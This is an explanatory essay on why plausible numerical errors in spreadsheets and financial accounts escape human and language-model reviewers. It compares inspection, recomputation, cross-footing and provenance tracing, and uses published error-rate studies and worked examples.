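# Why plausible numerical errors slip past both human and model reviewers

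## What a plausible numerical error is and how figures are checked

A plausible numerical error is a wrong figure whose size, format and surroundings give a reader no reason to doubt it. Such errors turn up in budgets, company accounts, valuations and other work built on numbers. Researchers have studied them in spreadsheets since at least the early 1990s, and more recently have tested whether AI language models can find wrong figures in financial documents. People and models both miss a good share of them. It is still unclear whether the best way to catch them is to read more carefully, redo the arithmetic, go back to the source documents, or add a model as another reader.

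Many numerical errors are easy to spot. Excel shows #DIV/0! when a formula divides by zero and #VALUE! when it refers to the wrong type of data. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, expect the person building the spreadsheet to catch most of these errors, though they had occasionally found such codes in spreadsheets already in use. Impossible or extreme values are nearly as easy to spot because a program can look for them. The State of Indiana's *Audit Definitions* gives the example of a limit test that picks out anyone with more than 60 working hours in a week. A total that doesn't match the column above it is also easy to find if someone adds up the column.

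*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), a test set of errors in financial documents, includes both easy and plausible cases. One example is an impossible time, which a reader can reject on sight. Another is a claim about growth in passenger numbers that contradicts a table elsewhere in the document. The growth claim looks fine by itself, so a reader has to find the table and compare the two to notice the error.

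A wrong figure's format can reveal the error, whatever its size. In *FinVerBench*, Panda (2026) altered figures in real company accounts to test language models. An altered figure could come out as $534.66 million in a statement that otherwise used whole millions, so Panda also made a version with rounded figures.

Many of these figures are in financial models, which are spreadsheets that turn assumptions about a business into projected accounts. A model has inputs (prices, volumes, growth rates), formulas that calculate from them, and usually three linked statements. The income statement shows revenue, costs and profit over a period, the balance sheet shows what the company owns and owes on a given date, and the cash flow statement shows the cash that came in and went out. Assets must equal liabilities plus equity, the profit on the income statement must match the profit that opens the cash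 flow statement, and the closing cash on the cash flow statement must match the cash on the balance sheet.

### Four ways to check a figure

*Judgement-based review* means reading figures and formulas and deciding whether they look right, without rederiving each one. *Spreadsheet Risk Management in Organisations* (Rittweger and Langan, 2010) describes a very light form, "eyeballing", in which someone checks whether a spreadsheet looks reasonable or asks a colleague to. In slower, more thorough reviews, inspectors go through every formula cell.

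Auditors use a more disciplined form of eyeballing called analytical procedures. The PCAOB, the US body that oversees auditors of public companies, defines these in its audit-evidence standard, *AS 1105*, as evaluations based on "plausible relationships among both financial and nonfinancial data". An auditor might multiply a company's average debt by a reasonable interest rate and compare the result with the interest expense in the accounts. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Financial Audit Manual* (2025), the premise is that such relationships continue unless error, fraud or changed circumstances disturb them. The method catches large errors but misses those small enough to fit the expected relationship.

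*Recomputation* means calculating a figure again from its inputs and comparing the result with the reported figure. *Cross-footing* means checking that rows, columns and linked statements add up to the totals they share. AccountingCoach, a teaching site, illustrates cross-footing with a table of the hours three employees worked for three clients. Adam's column adds up to 121, Beth's to 176 and Cindy's to 66. The auditor adds up, or "foots", each column, then checks that the three totals add up to the 363 at the bottom of the "Total" column.

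*Provenance tracing* means following a figure back to the document or record it came from and comparing the two. How much this proves depends on how reliable that source is. AS 1105 ranks original documents above photocopies, and evidence from a knowledgeable independent source above evidence from inside the company alone.

Auditors often combine these checks. GAO's manual puts footing, cross-footing and tracing to the ledger under "recalculation". In its example, the auditor recalculates quantity times unit cost for each item in an inventory list, foots the list, and traces the total to the general ledger. It is still useful to separate the checks when studying which errors go undetected, because they catch different errors.

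### One sheet, four errors

A sheet of regional sales might list North at 412, South at 305, West at 283 and the total at 1,000. The total cell should hold a live formula that adds the three regions and updates when any of them changes.

In the first example, someone types 1,010 into the total cell. This *typed total* is a hard-coded figure, which means a number in a cell where a reader would expect a formula or link.

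In the *swapped digits* error, the formula is back in place, but someone keys North as 421 instead of 412. The formula works correctly and gives 1,009.

In the next version, the figures for all three regions are right, but the formula's range stops at South. It leaves out West and gives 717, the *short sum*.

Finally, someone copies last year's figure for North, 398, into this year's sheet. The formula gives 986. This is the *stale figure*.

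| Error | Sheet shows | Judgement-based review | Recomputation | Cross-footing | Provenance tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed total | 412, 305, 283; total 1,010 | Perhaps, if the reviewer opens the total cell and finds no formula | Yes: the inputs give 1,000 | Yes: the column does not add to its total | Only if the reviewer has a separate record of total sales |
| Swapped digits | 421, 305, 283; total 1,009 | Unlikely: 421 is as believable as 412 | No: the inputs give 1,009 | No: the column adds up | Yes: the sales record has 412 |
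| Short sum | 412, 305, 283; total 717 | Perhaps, if the reviewer reads the range or finds 717 too low | Yes: the inputs give 1,000 | Yes: the column does not add to its total | Only if the reviewer has a separate record of total sales |
| Stale figure | 398, 305, 283; total 986 | Perhaps, if the reviewer has last year's sheet and sees that North has not moved | No: the inputs give 986 | No: the column adds up | Yes, if the reviewer uses this year's record |

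The sheet still adds up despite the swapped digits and the stale figure, so nothing on it reveals either error. Building it into a full model doesn't help. Leaving tax aside, if the income statement takes its revenue from the total cell, the extra 9 from the swapped digits raises profit by 9. If customers haven't paid yet, it also raises the money they owe by 9, so the balance sheet still balances. Only a figure from outside this chain of calculations, such as a sales total that the billing department prepared separately, would conflict with the sheet.

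Some of the table's "yes" entries also depend on how the reviewer does the check. Excel gets 717 each time it recalculates the short sum, so the reviewer has to recompute the total from the inputs, not from the existing formula. Comparing the sheet with a linked income statement won't reveal the error, since both will show 717. A reviewer who traces the stale figure to last year's report will find 398 there and mark it as correct.

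Under Panda's definition, a set of statements S contains an error if it violates at least one of a list of accounting constraints c₁ to cₘ. The sheet with the swapped digits satisfies them all, so it contains no error. This definition is sensible for a test that shows a model only the statements, because no reviewer could find the swap from the sheet alone. But a good score on such a test is not evidence that the model can catch errors that still add up.

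### Kinds of spreadsheet error

Spreadsheet researchers usually start from a classification by Raymond Panko and Richard Halverson, which *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2008) restates and revises. It distinguishes quantitative errors, which make a current value wrong, from qualitative errors, which leave current values right but make a later error more likely. If someone had typed the correct 1,000 over the formula, that would be a qualitative error, because the total would be right at first but would not update when a region's figure changed.

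Quantitative errors come in three classes. Mechanical errors are slips in typing or pointing, like the swapped digits. They are common in experiments, although the survey *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) notes that mistyped numbers in particular have been quite rare. Logic errors are formulas that use the wrong method or express the right method wrongly. Omission errors leave out something the model should contain. If an East region never got a row, for example, there would be no cell for a reviewer to question. In *Thinking is Bad* (2008), Panko replaces these three classes with slips and lapses, formula errors, and modelling errors, partly because people detect them at very different rates.

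The classes are harder to apply to a finished spreadsheet. Powell and colleagues point out that an auditor who sees only the finished file often cannot tell a typing error from an error in logic. The short sum, for example, might be a slip of the mouse or a misunderstanding of what the total should cover. The stale figure is also hard to classify. One later taxonomy counts out-of-date data as a qualitative error, which puzzles Powell and colleagues, since old data presumably makes the current numbers wrong. A decade later, *Comprehensive review for common types of errors using spreadsheets* (2019) still used the mechanical, logic and omission classes and still reported no accepted classification.

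Researchers also count errors in different ways. The usual measure is the cell error rate, the share of a spreadsheet's formula cells that contain an error. At least one well-known audit used the share of all non-empty cells instead. Panko and Halverson counted an error only in the cell where it occurred. Under their rule, the swapped digits count as one error, even though they also make the total wrong.

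### Scoring a reviewer

Studies of human and model reviewers often use three measures. The *detection rate*, or recall, is the share of all errors that a reviewer finds. The *false-positive rate* is the share of correct items that the reviewer flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are actually wrong.

Suppose a reviewer checks 100 figures, 20 of them wrong, and flags 16 of the wrong figures and 4 of the correct ones. The detection rate is 80%, because the reviewer caught 16 of the 20 errors. The false-positive rate is 5%, because the reviewer flagged 4 of the 80 correct figures. Precision is 80%, because 16 of the 20 flagged figures are wrong. If the same reviewer checks 1,000 figures of which only 10 are wrong, then at the same rates the reviewer finds 8 errors and wrongly flags about 50 correct figures. Precision drops to about 14% only because errors are rarer, as they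 tend to be outside a test.

A detection rate means little without a false-positive rate. In the full set of cases that Panda generated, 97.8% contain an error, so a program that flagged every case would be right 97.8% of the time. It would detect every error, but its false-positive rate would be 100%. Panda reports detection, precision and false positives separately, and also reports whether a model that flags a case points to the right line. For example, a reviewer who calls the regional sheet wrong because West looks low has not found the swapped digits.

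### Planted errors, natural errors and materiality

Researchers can calculate a detection rate only if they know how many errors there are, so they usually plant the errors themselves and count how many a reviewer misses. Lovering, Ebner and colleagues (2025), in *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents*, had experts insert an inconsistency by hand into each test document. Panda used a program that picks one line in a set of accounts and raises or lowers it by 0.5% to 20%.

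A natural error is one that the people who prepared the document made themselves, so there is no answer key. An auditor who finds 12 errors in a company's model can't tell whether it contains 13 or 40. Panko notes that when several people inspect the same spreadsheet separately, their results allow a statistical estimate of how many errors remain, but the estimate is generally too low if it ignores that some types of error are harder to find than others. Natural errors can also complicate the scoring of tests that use planted errors. Lovering (2025) reports that GPT-5, the best-performing model in the study, also found previously undiscovered inconsistencies. A scorer who used only the answer key would have counted these as false alarms.

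Finding an error does not show that it is *material*, meaning large or important enough to change a user's decision. The swapped digits overstate total sales by 0.9% and the typed total by 1.0%. The stale figure understates them by 1.4%, and the short sum by 28.3%. A common rule of thumb in accounting sets a preliminary threshold of 5%, which only the short sum exceeds. But Panda notes that the US Securities and Exchange Commission warned in 1999 that no numerical threshold alone can determine whether an error is material. Powell and colleagues make a similar point about spreadsheets, saying that a 1% error could be devastating in one and a 10% error inconsequential in another.

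GAO's manual lists circumstances in which an auditor may judge a small misstatement material, including when it turns a loss into a profit or affects compliance with a contract. If the company's loan agreement requires sales of at least 1,005, the swapped digits hide a breach. An error can also change another figure much more than it changes the total. North's sales grew by 3.5%, from 398 to 412, but the swapped digits give a growth rate of 5.8% and the stale figure gives zero. Either error changes total sales by less than 1.5%, yet could mislead a manager deciding whether to hire more staff in the North.

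## The case for careful human inspection

The best-known argument for checking spreadsheets by careful reading comes from Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii, who has studied spreadsheet errors since the 1990s. Drawing on psychology, he argues that people make errors at a low and fairly steady rate in every kind of mental work, including building spreadsheets, and that they are much worse at finding errors than at avoiding them. He concludes that only a slow inspection of every formula, by several people, will remove most of the errors in a large spreadsheet.

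In *Compliance-Appropriate Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (2006) recommends an inspection procedure that Fagan developed for software at IBM in the 1970s. The developer first explains a section of the work to the inspectors, who then check it separately, often for about two hours. Afterwards they meet to compare the errors they found, agree on which are real and rate how serious they are, leaving the fixes for later.

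Inspectors read every formula because an error can turn up anywhere. Complex formulas are more likely to be wrong than simple ones, but Panko points out in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) that a spreadsheet probably has tens of ordinary formulas for each obviously risky one, so a reviewer who checks only the risky ones is likely to miss most of the errors. He also doubts the value of eyeballing, because he knows of no evidence that it substantially reduces errors. He expects a full round of team inspection to remove 60% to 80% of errors.

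### How often people make errors

Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, puts the normal error rate at 1% to 5% for tasks such as writing, calculating and programming. In four large collections totaling about 10,000 software inspections, the average error rate ranged from 1.9% to 3.7% of lines of code. In 14 laboratory studies, the 967 people who built spreadsheets on their own had an average cell error rate of 3.9%.

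Panko puts great weight on this match, writing in *Thinking is Bad* that if spreadsheet research had produced different rates, it would certainly be wrong. That goes too far, because no spreadsheet result could then count against the theory. The match is still good evidence that spreadsheet users aren't unusually careless.

Even a 1% error rate adds up along a chain of calculations. If a final figure depends on N cells, and each is wrong with probability e, the chance that at least one of them is wrong is 1 − (1 − e)ᴺ. With e at 1%, this chance is 18% for 20 cells and 63% for 100 cells. With e at 5%, it is 64% for 20 cells and 99% for 100.

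In *Hitting the Wall*, Panko (1996) gives this formula and then says that a 1% error rate over only ten or twenty cells brings the chance of an error very close to 100%. The formula gives 10% for ten cells and 18% for twenty. The error is plausible because the sentence fits the argument and the formula above it is correct, so a reader has to do the calculation to notice.

The experiment in the same paper fits the formula much better. Panko asked 72 business students to build a spreadsheet for a bid on a garden-sized wall, in either lava rock or brick. He chose an easy problem in case earlier experiments had produced high error rates only because their tasks were hard or needed accounting knowledge. His model answer had 25 cells. The students made 30 errors, a rate of 1.7% per cell, and 27 of the 72 spreadsheets (38%) were wrong, close to the 35% the formula predicts. Eleven of the 30 errors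 came from forgetting that each crew had two people.

### Why the estimates differ

Reported error rates vary between 1% and 5% partly because researchers use different denominators. Panko counted all 25 cells in the wall problem, but only 13 held formulas. Dividing the same 30 errors by formula cells alone gives 3.2%, nearly double the published rate.

Measured error rates also depend on when researchers count the errors. The survey *Spreadsheet Errors* lists an experiment in which experienced users made errors in 9.3% of formula cells, but the experimenter counted these before the users could correct them, so many would never have reached a finished spreadsheet.

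Researchers also disagree about what an error is. Powell and colleagues describe an audit of three large workbooks at one company, in which the auditors marked 1,832 of 60,446 cells (3.0%) as errors. If only the 241 quantitative errors are counted, the rate falls to 0.4%.

The same problem affects Panko's average for field audits, which is 5.2% over 43 working spreadsheets. Thirty of the 43 come from one source, which had a rate of 6.9%. Powell and colleagues point out that this source counted the "issues" auditors raised on first drafts, and that the developers then revised each model an average of six times. The average for the other 13 spreadsheets is about 1.3%.

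An audit counts only the errors that the auditors find. In one field inspection, a three-person team found errors in 1.2% of a module's 3,856 cells. A British tax auditor found errors in only 0.4% of formula cells across seven spreadsheets, but Panko thinks the method, which kept costs down, probably couldn't catch most errors. If inspectors miss about half of the errors, the true rates are about twice the reported ones.

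Powell and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too weak for a reliable estimate, although no study of actual spreadsheets has found errors to be rare. Nobody seems to have produced a better range since, and Thorne and Collins (2026) still give roughly 1% to 5% in *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*.

A single average can also hide operations that are very error-prone. *Kale* (2026), which introduces a spreadsheet system meant to prevent certain errors, includes a user study in which people did tasks containing known traps. With an ordinary spreadsheet program, between 30% and 83% of attempts went wrong on four of the five traps, and none on the fifth. These rates are per attempt at a risky task, whereas the 3.9% average is per cell, so they don't contradict it. But they suggest that "low and steady" describes a whole spreadsheet better than any particular step in building one.

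### How many errors inspectors find

Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, tested team inspection on 60 undergraduates studying management information systems. He gave them a spreadsheet with eight planted errors. Each student first inspected it alone for 45 minutes and could not leave early. The students then inspected it again in 20 groups of three.

Individuals working alone found 63% of the eight errors, or about five. The groups reported 83%, or between six and seven. Most of the gain came from the errors that were hardest for individuals to find.

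After meeting, the groups reported only errors that at least one member had already found, and one group left out an error that a member had found. The whole improvement came from combining three people's lists, which led Panko to ask whether the meeting was necessary. Three inspectors with independent 63% chances of catching each error would together find about 95% of errors, but some errors are hard for everyone to find.

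Other experiments give similar results for people working alone. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Static Analysis Programs Versus Manual Inspection*, Aurigemma and Panko (2014) report that 982 participants in eight laboratory experiments found 63% of planted errors. By 2016, Panko had counted nine experiments with over 1,000 participants, and the average had fallen to 60%. Results vary considerably between studies. Powell and colleagues cite one experiment in which participants found 67% of the errors and another in which people working alone found only a third.

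In *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection*, Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues (1996) tested whether a better layout could help people find errors. They asked 113 MBA students to look for eight planted errors in a one-page spreadsheet. Four groups had conventional versions, on paper or on screen, with or without the formulas. A fifth group had a printout with each formula in small type under its result.

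Overall, the students found only about half the errors. Those with paper copies found more than those using a screen, but took longer. The special printout didn't help people find errors, though it seemed to reduce the number of correct items they flagged as errors.

Students who could see the formulas did no better than students who saw only the numbers, which raises doubts about a method that depends on reading formulas. The one-page sheet may have been small enough for a careful reader to check the results without them. That would be much harder in a model with thousands of formulas, so the result may not carry over. But it does show that reviewers can look at a formula and still miss what is wrong with it.

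### Which errors inspectors miss

In *Thinking is Bad*, Panko roughly estimates detection rates of 85% to 99% for slips such as typing errors, 40% to 60% for wrong formulas, and close to zero for modelling errors, such as leaving out a whole region. *Spreadsheet Errors* reports that inspectors detect close to 90% only of typing and pointing errors in short formulas, and far fewer of the same errors in long ones.

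Studies of errors that people made naturally support the same conclusion, though less strongly. In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010), Aurigemma and Panko gave student inspectors 44 spreadsheets containing 97 errors that earlier students had made. The inspectors found 56% of the errors overall, including 69% of those in which the builder had the right idea but entered it wrongly and 48% of those in which the idea itself was wrong.

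The same paper reports an experiment by Anderson that fits Panko's ranking badly. Anderson asked 65 spreadsheet users to look for 15 planted errors, and they found 37% on average. Their results varied widely by error:

| Planted error | Share of users who found it |
|---|---|
| Formula omits a variable | 58% |
| Formula uses the wrong range | 57% |
| Formula has 25 where it should refer to cell C25 | 55% |
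| Typing error in the data | 32% |
| Formula adds up values it should not | 17% |
| Number stored as text | 15% |
| Error in a lookup formula | 6% |

Only about a third of users found the typing error in the data, which should have been among the errors found most often if slips were easy to find. It is the same kind of error as the swapped digits in the regional sales sheet. Panko's high detection rate for slips probably depends on the slip looking odd to the inspector, and a wrong but reasonable input doesn't look odd.

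The omitted variable doesn't fit the ranking either, since over half the users noticed it. But users could read the formula it was missing from, so this result may not apply to a cost that has no row at all.

Data-entry errors escape detection in practice. Thorne and Collins classified 121 publicly reported spreadsheet failures from 1995 to 2026. Formula and logic errors caused 35 of them, data-entry errors 19, and errors in moving or rearranging data another 17. In one of the data-entry cases, a single mistyped date got through the controls of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, a very large institution, and cost it about $92 million. News reports favour dramatic failures, so these counts don't show how common each type of error is.

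### Speed, experience and confidence

Inspectors find fewer errors when they spend less time looking. *Compliance-Appropriate Spreadsheet Testing* reports a result that Panko left out of his 1999 paper. A separate group of students, who could stop when they felt they had done all they could, took 32 minutes on average and found 52% of the errors, compared with 63% for students who had to stay for 45 minutes. People appear to stop while there are still errors they could find.

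The evidence on experience is mixed. In an earlier experiment, Galletta and other colleagues tested 30 certified public accountants and 30 MBA students. Panko reports that the accountants did slightly better, and that people with spreadsheet experience worked faster but found almost exactly the same share of errors as those without it. Powell and colleagues, however, report that expertise in both accounting and spreadsheets contributed to success in the same study. They also cite a web survey in which experienced users found a much higher percentage of errors than novices.

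Practice at finding errors may matter more than years of using spreadsheets. In an experiment reported in *Effects of error factors and prior incremental practice on spreadsheet error detection* (2001), detection depended on the type of error, how prominent it was, and whether participants had practised looking for errors. Most participants in laboratory studies have had no such practice.

People are also poor judges of how well they have done. *Spreadsheet Errors* describes an experiment in which the median developer put the chance of having made an error at 10%, but 86% had made one. When the experimenters later asked who thought they were among the 14% with a correct spreadsheet, well over half raised their hands.

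There is less evidence of overconfidence among people inspecting spreadsheets than among people judging spreadsheets they built themselves, but Panko's 1999 participants were also overconfident when they inspected alone. He attributes this to people remembering the errors they catch and having no way of knowing how many they missed. An inspector who finds five errors feels thorough whether the spreadsheet contained five or eight.

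People who build spreadsheets may be especially bad at checking their own work. In the wall experiment, Panko gave 19 students their own incorrect spreadsheets back and taught them for 20 minutes how to look for errors. He didn't tell them whether anything was wrong. Only three of the 19 (16%) found and fixed their errors, compared with about half in the experiments where people inspected someone else's spreadsheet. The comparison is loose because the errors were different, but someone who forgot the second crew member while building the spreadsheet may well forget again while checking it.

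### What remains after an inspection

Suppose a model has 1,000 formulas and a 1% error rate, so it starts with ten errors on average. An inspector who finds 63% of them leaves 3.7. Each formula then has a 0.37% chance (0.01 × 0.37) of still being wrong. If errors are independent, the chance that all 1,000 formulas are correct is 0.9963¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2.5%. A team that finds 83% of the errors leaves 1.7 and raises that chance to about 18%.

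| Inspection | Errors left, starting at 1% | Chance of a clean model | Errors left, starting at 5% | Chance of a clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.004% | 50 | Practically zero |
| One person (63%) | 3.7 | 2.5% | 18.5 | Practically zero |
| Team of three (83%) | 1.7 | 18% | 8.5 | 0.02% |

A second round of inspection would help. If another team also found 83% of the remaining errors, only 0.3 would be left on average, and the chance of an error-free model would be about 75%. But the errors the first team missed are probably harder to find, so the second team is likely to find a smaller share. Software companies run several rounds of testing and, by Panko's figures, still end up with errors in 0.1% to 0.3% of lines. At that rate, a model with 1,000 formulas would have one to three errors.

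The calculation also treats every error as equally easy to find. In one experiment that Panko cites, 45% of the errors people made were logic errors, 23% were mechanical and 31% were omissions. If an inspector found logic and mechanical errors at the midpoints of the detection ranges in *Thinking is Bad*, and found no omissions, they would catch only about 44% of the errors. More than half of the missed errors would be omissions, and nearly all the rest would be logic errors. On these figures, inspection reduces the number of errors in a model, but those that remain are mostly the kinds that another inspection would also miss.

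Preventing errors can help as much as inspecting for them. In an experiment that Panko ran with Halverson, people who built a spreadsheet alone had a cell error rate of 4.6%, while groups of three working on the same task had a rate of 1.0%. This 78% reduction is close to what Panko's three-person inspections achieved, although the exact size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 15 groups. Panko argues that massive testing is the only response that has proven effective in other fields, but this result is a reason for companies to have people build important models together as well as inspect them together.

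### Students and toy spreadsheets

Much of this evidence comes from students working on small, artificial spreadsheets. Powell and colleagues warn against applying the results of such experiments to spreadsheets in real use. A company's model is usually large, built by a team over a long period, and used repeatedly. Someone who uses a model every month has more chances to notice an error than a student with 45 minutes.

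Professionals have not done much better in tests, however. Anderson's 65 participants had used spreadsheets for an average of 6.8 years, but their detection rate was 37%, well below the students' 63%. Their test was different and may have been harder, so this doesn't mean that experience hurts. The result still suggests that low detection rates are not limited to students. In the Galletta experiments, which included the 30 accountants, no participant found every error.

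Research on programmers has found similar results. In *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections* (1978), Myers studied 59 highly experienced professionals who tested a small program using seven methods. The most effective methods had pairs of people test the program independently and then pool their findings. Panko cites this study among those in which individuals caught only about 40% of defects. Myers also found very large differences between individuals, so a company that relies on one reviewer risks getting a weak one.

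Experience may reduce the number of errors people make. On the wall problem, undergraduates had a cell error rate of 2.2%, compared with 1.1% for MBA students with at least 250 hours of development experience. Panko reports no significant difference between the groups, but at that rate the 17 experienced students would have made only about five errors in total, too few to rule out a real difference. In his 2016 paper, he accepts that novices often make about twice as many errors as experienced people. Even at half the novice rate, a model with 1,000 formulas would contain several errors.

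The laboratory results are probably too optimistic, if anything, because the test spreadsheets were small. A single page is easier to hold in mind than a workbook with dozens of linked sheets, and Panko expects detection to fall as spreadsheets become more complex. But professional inspectors can take much longer. In Panko's experience, a commercial inspection takes three to five people about 50 hours each, though the time varies widely. Powell's team spent an average of 3.25 hours on each of 50 working spreadsheets it audited. Both kinds of inspection look for natural errors, whose total number is unknown, so neither yields a detection rate. A 50-hour inspection might find far more than 63% of the errors, but the laboratory experiments can't show whether it does.

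## The case for recomputation and cross-footing

In Anderson's experiment, 43% of spreadsheet users failed to notice a formula that added up the wrong range of cells. Adding up the column on a calculator would have exposed the error. The basic argument for mechanical checks is that a reviewer shouldn't use judgement on anything arithmetic can settle. People get tired and tend to accept a figure that looks about right, while a program adds up every column the same way, however many pages it has checked and however believable the printed total is.

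Another advantage of cross-footing is that a little algebra shows exactly which errors a set of totals can catch, while no similar calculation exists for the errors a person will catch by reading the page.

### Which errors still add up

We can write all the figures on a sheet as a list, or vector, x. Each total gives an equation. On the regional sales sheet, x is (North, South, West, Total), and the only equation is North + South + West − Total = 0. A sheet's equations together take the form Ax = 0, where each row of A holds the coefficients of one equation. For the regional sheet, A is the single row (1, 1, 1, −1).

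Suppose the correct figures are x, but the sheet shows x + e, where e lists the error in each figure. The check calculates A(x + e) = Ax + Ae. Since Ax = 0, the result is Ae, and the sheet passes exactly when Ae = 0.

For the typed total, e = (0, 0, 0, 10), so Ae = −10 and the check fails. For the swapped digits, e = (9, 0, 0, 9) because the formula carries the extra 9 into the total, so Ae = 9 − 9 = 0 and the sheet passes. The size of the error doesn't matter. If someone typed 4,120 for North, the formula would give a total of 4,708 and the column would still add up.

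A table with totals in both directions gives a reviewer more to work with. Here are the same sales split into half-years:

| | First half | Second half | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 200 | 212 | 412 |
| South | 150 | 155 | 305 |
| West | 140 | 143 | 283 |
| Total | 490 | 510 | 1,000 |

Suppose someone retyping this table enters 221 instead of 212 for North's second half. North's row now adds up to 421, but its stated total is 412. The second-half column adds up to 519, but its stated total is 510. Both are off by 9, and the row and column cross at the wrong figure. In a table of any size, every figure, including each total, is part of one row check and one column check, so a single wrong figure always breaks exactly two checks and lies where that row and column cross.

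Several wrong figures can cancel out, however. If North's first half goes up by 9 and its second half down by 9, while South's figures move the opposite way, every total stays the same. More generally, a table with r rows and c columns, plus totals, has (r + 1)(c + 1) figures. There are r + 1 row equations and c + 1 column equations, but one is redundant because it holds whenever the others do, which leaves r + c + 1 independent equations. The errors that pass therefore form a family with (r + 1)(c + 1) − (r + c + 1) = rc dimensions, so all rc figures inside the table can be wrong by any amount, as long as the totals change to match.

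When an input to a live spreadsheet is wrong, the formulas change the totals to match, which would happen only by coincidence in a retyped table. Let z be the list of inputs and let x = Bz be the full table that the formulas produce. If the formulas are right, the table adds up for any inputs, so AB = 0. Input errors d then change the table by e = Bd, and Ae = ABd = 0, so wrong inputs of any size pass the check. The family of errors that pass has rc dimensions, one for each input, so it consists of exactly the errors that wrong inputs would produce.

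Cross-footing is most useful where people copy or retype figures. In a spreadsheet with live formulas, it tests the formulas, but a reviewer needs an outside source to test the inputs. Links between financial statements provide more constraints to check, and the rule-based verifier in *FinVerBench* applies constraints of this kind. In a working model, however, formulas also connect the statements, so these checks still don't test the inputs.

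### Recomputing from the inputs

Some formula errors also leave every column adding up to its total. Suppose the regional sheet has a column for a 5% sales commission: 20.60 for North, 15.25 for South and 14.15 for West, or 50.00 in all. If West's formula refers to South's sales by mistake, West's commission becomes 15.25 and the total becomes 51.10. The column still adds up, so cross-footing doesn't reveal the mistake. A reviewer who calculates 5% of West's sales of 283 gets 14.15 and sees the error.

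Full recomputation can catch wrong ranges, references and methods as well as wrong totals. But the reviewer has to rebuild the calculation from a description of what it should do, not from the existing formulas.

A separate rebuild isn't fully independent if both people misunderstand the task in the same way. If the 11 crew-size errors in Panko's wall experiment came from 11 different students, about 15% of the class forgot the second crew member. Two students working separately would then both forget in about 2% of cases, and their answers could agree and both be wrong. That is far below the 15% risk for one student working alone, but the risk would be higher for a mistake that nearly everyone makes.

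Rebuilding a model takes time, but so does inspecting its formulas. *Spreadsheet Assurance by "Control Around" is a Viable Alternative* (2008) estimates that an experienced auditor needs about three minutes to inspect each distinct formula. A moderately sized spreadsheet has 500 to 1,500 of them, so inspecting them all takes 25 to 75 hours, which is often out of proportion to the time it took to build the spreadsheet. A reviewer who rebuilds only the main results might need less time, and would learn whether those results are right for the inputs given. However, a match on those inputs doesn't rule out a formula that will fail when the inputs change.

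### How rounding hides errors

Published accounts usually round figures to thousands or millions, so correct figures often don't add up. If three regions each have sales of 10.4 million, the total is 31.2 million. A table in whole millions shows 10, 10 and 10, with a total of 31.

Rounding to the nearest unit changes a figure by at most half a unit. In a column of n figures, rounding can change the sum by up to n/2 units and the printed total by another 1/2, so the two can differ by up to (n + 1)/2 units even when every figure is correctly rounded. For 20 items in millions of dollars, this limit is 10.5, so a reviewer who wants no false alarms has to accept gaps of up to $10 million, even though a wrong figure could also cause a gap of that size.

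Most gaps are much smaller, because some figures round up and others round down. If the rounding errors are independent and evenly spread, a column of 20 items will be out by more than 3 units less than 1% of the time. Following up every gap above 3 would catch many more errors and raise only a few false alarms. But an error of one or two units would still look like rounding. The smallest change that Panda planted was 0.5%, which is a single unit on a line of 200.

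Setting the tolerance too low also causes problems. Many companies file accounts in XBRL, a format that labels each figure so that software can read it. XBRL International's *Requirements for Calculations 1.1* explains that the older XBRL rule effectively required rounded figures to add up exactly, which led to frequent false warnings. The older rule also skipped a sum altogether if any figure in it appeared more than once in the report. Reports tend to repeat their most important figures, so sums that included them were especially likely to go unchecked.

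The replacement, XBRL International's *Calculations 1.1* (2024), handles both problems better. It treats each rounded figure as a range. In XBRL International's example, a figure reported as 5,000 to the nearest thousand can be anything from 4,500 to 5,500. If the same figure also appears as 5,500 to the nearest hundred, that gives a second range of 5,450 to 5,550, and the software uses only the overlap, 5,450 to 5,500. Repeating a figure used to turn the check off, but now makes it stricter.

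### Using the gap to find the error

When a total doesn't match, the size of the gap can help find the cause. Bookkeepers have long known that swapping two neighbouring digits changes a number by a multiple of 9. If the digits a and b are in the tens and units places, the swap turns 10a + b into 10b + a, a difference of 9(a − b). For digits further to the left, this difference is multiplied by 10, 100 and so on.

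Typing 421 instead of 412 gives a difference of 9. Typing 142 instead of 412 gives a difference of 270, which is 9 × 30. A reviewer can tell from the 30 that the swapped digits differ by 3 and are in the hundreds and tens places, and can then look for a figure that fits.

A difference divisible by 9 suggests swapped digits but doesn't prove it. One whole number in nine is a multiple of 9 anyway, and adding an extra zero to the end of a figure also changes it by a multiple of 9, since 10x − x = 9x. Rounding can also change the difference. The test doesn't help on the live regional sheet, where the swapped digits leave no difference to divide.

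Other slips have their own patterns. For example, a figure with the wrong sign makes the total wrong by twice that figure's value. Statistics Netherlands has software that uses such patterns to repair data. According to *Correction of rounding, typing, and sign errors with the deducorrect package*, it corrects typing errors, rounding errors, wrong signs and swapped values in figures that must satisfy linear equations. The methods were originally for balance accounts. A repaired table will add up, but it may still be wrong if more than one change would have made it add up.

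### Matching figures that appear more than once

Long financial documents often state the same figure in several places. BHP's 2024 annual report, for example, gives the company's net assets as $49,120 million in three tables. If these figures differed, at least one would be wrong. In the algebra above, each repeat adds an equation of the form xᵢ − xⱼ = 0.

Finding the pairs of numbers that should match is harder than comparing them. Labels vary from table to table, and figures with similar labels may refer to different years or different parts of a company. The number of possible pairs is also huge. In a set of Chinese auditor's reports, documents averaged 8,825 figures each, with 73,362 non-matching pairs for every true match.

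*Document-Level Tabular Numerical Cross-Checking* (Pang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes CoFiTCheck, a system built to find these pairs. First, a small language model reads each table with its chapter title and some surrounding text, and turns every figure into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what the figure refers to. Figures with similar meanings should have similar embeddings. The system then keeps only the pairs whose similarity is above a set threshold, which filters out nearly all the candidates.

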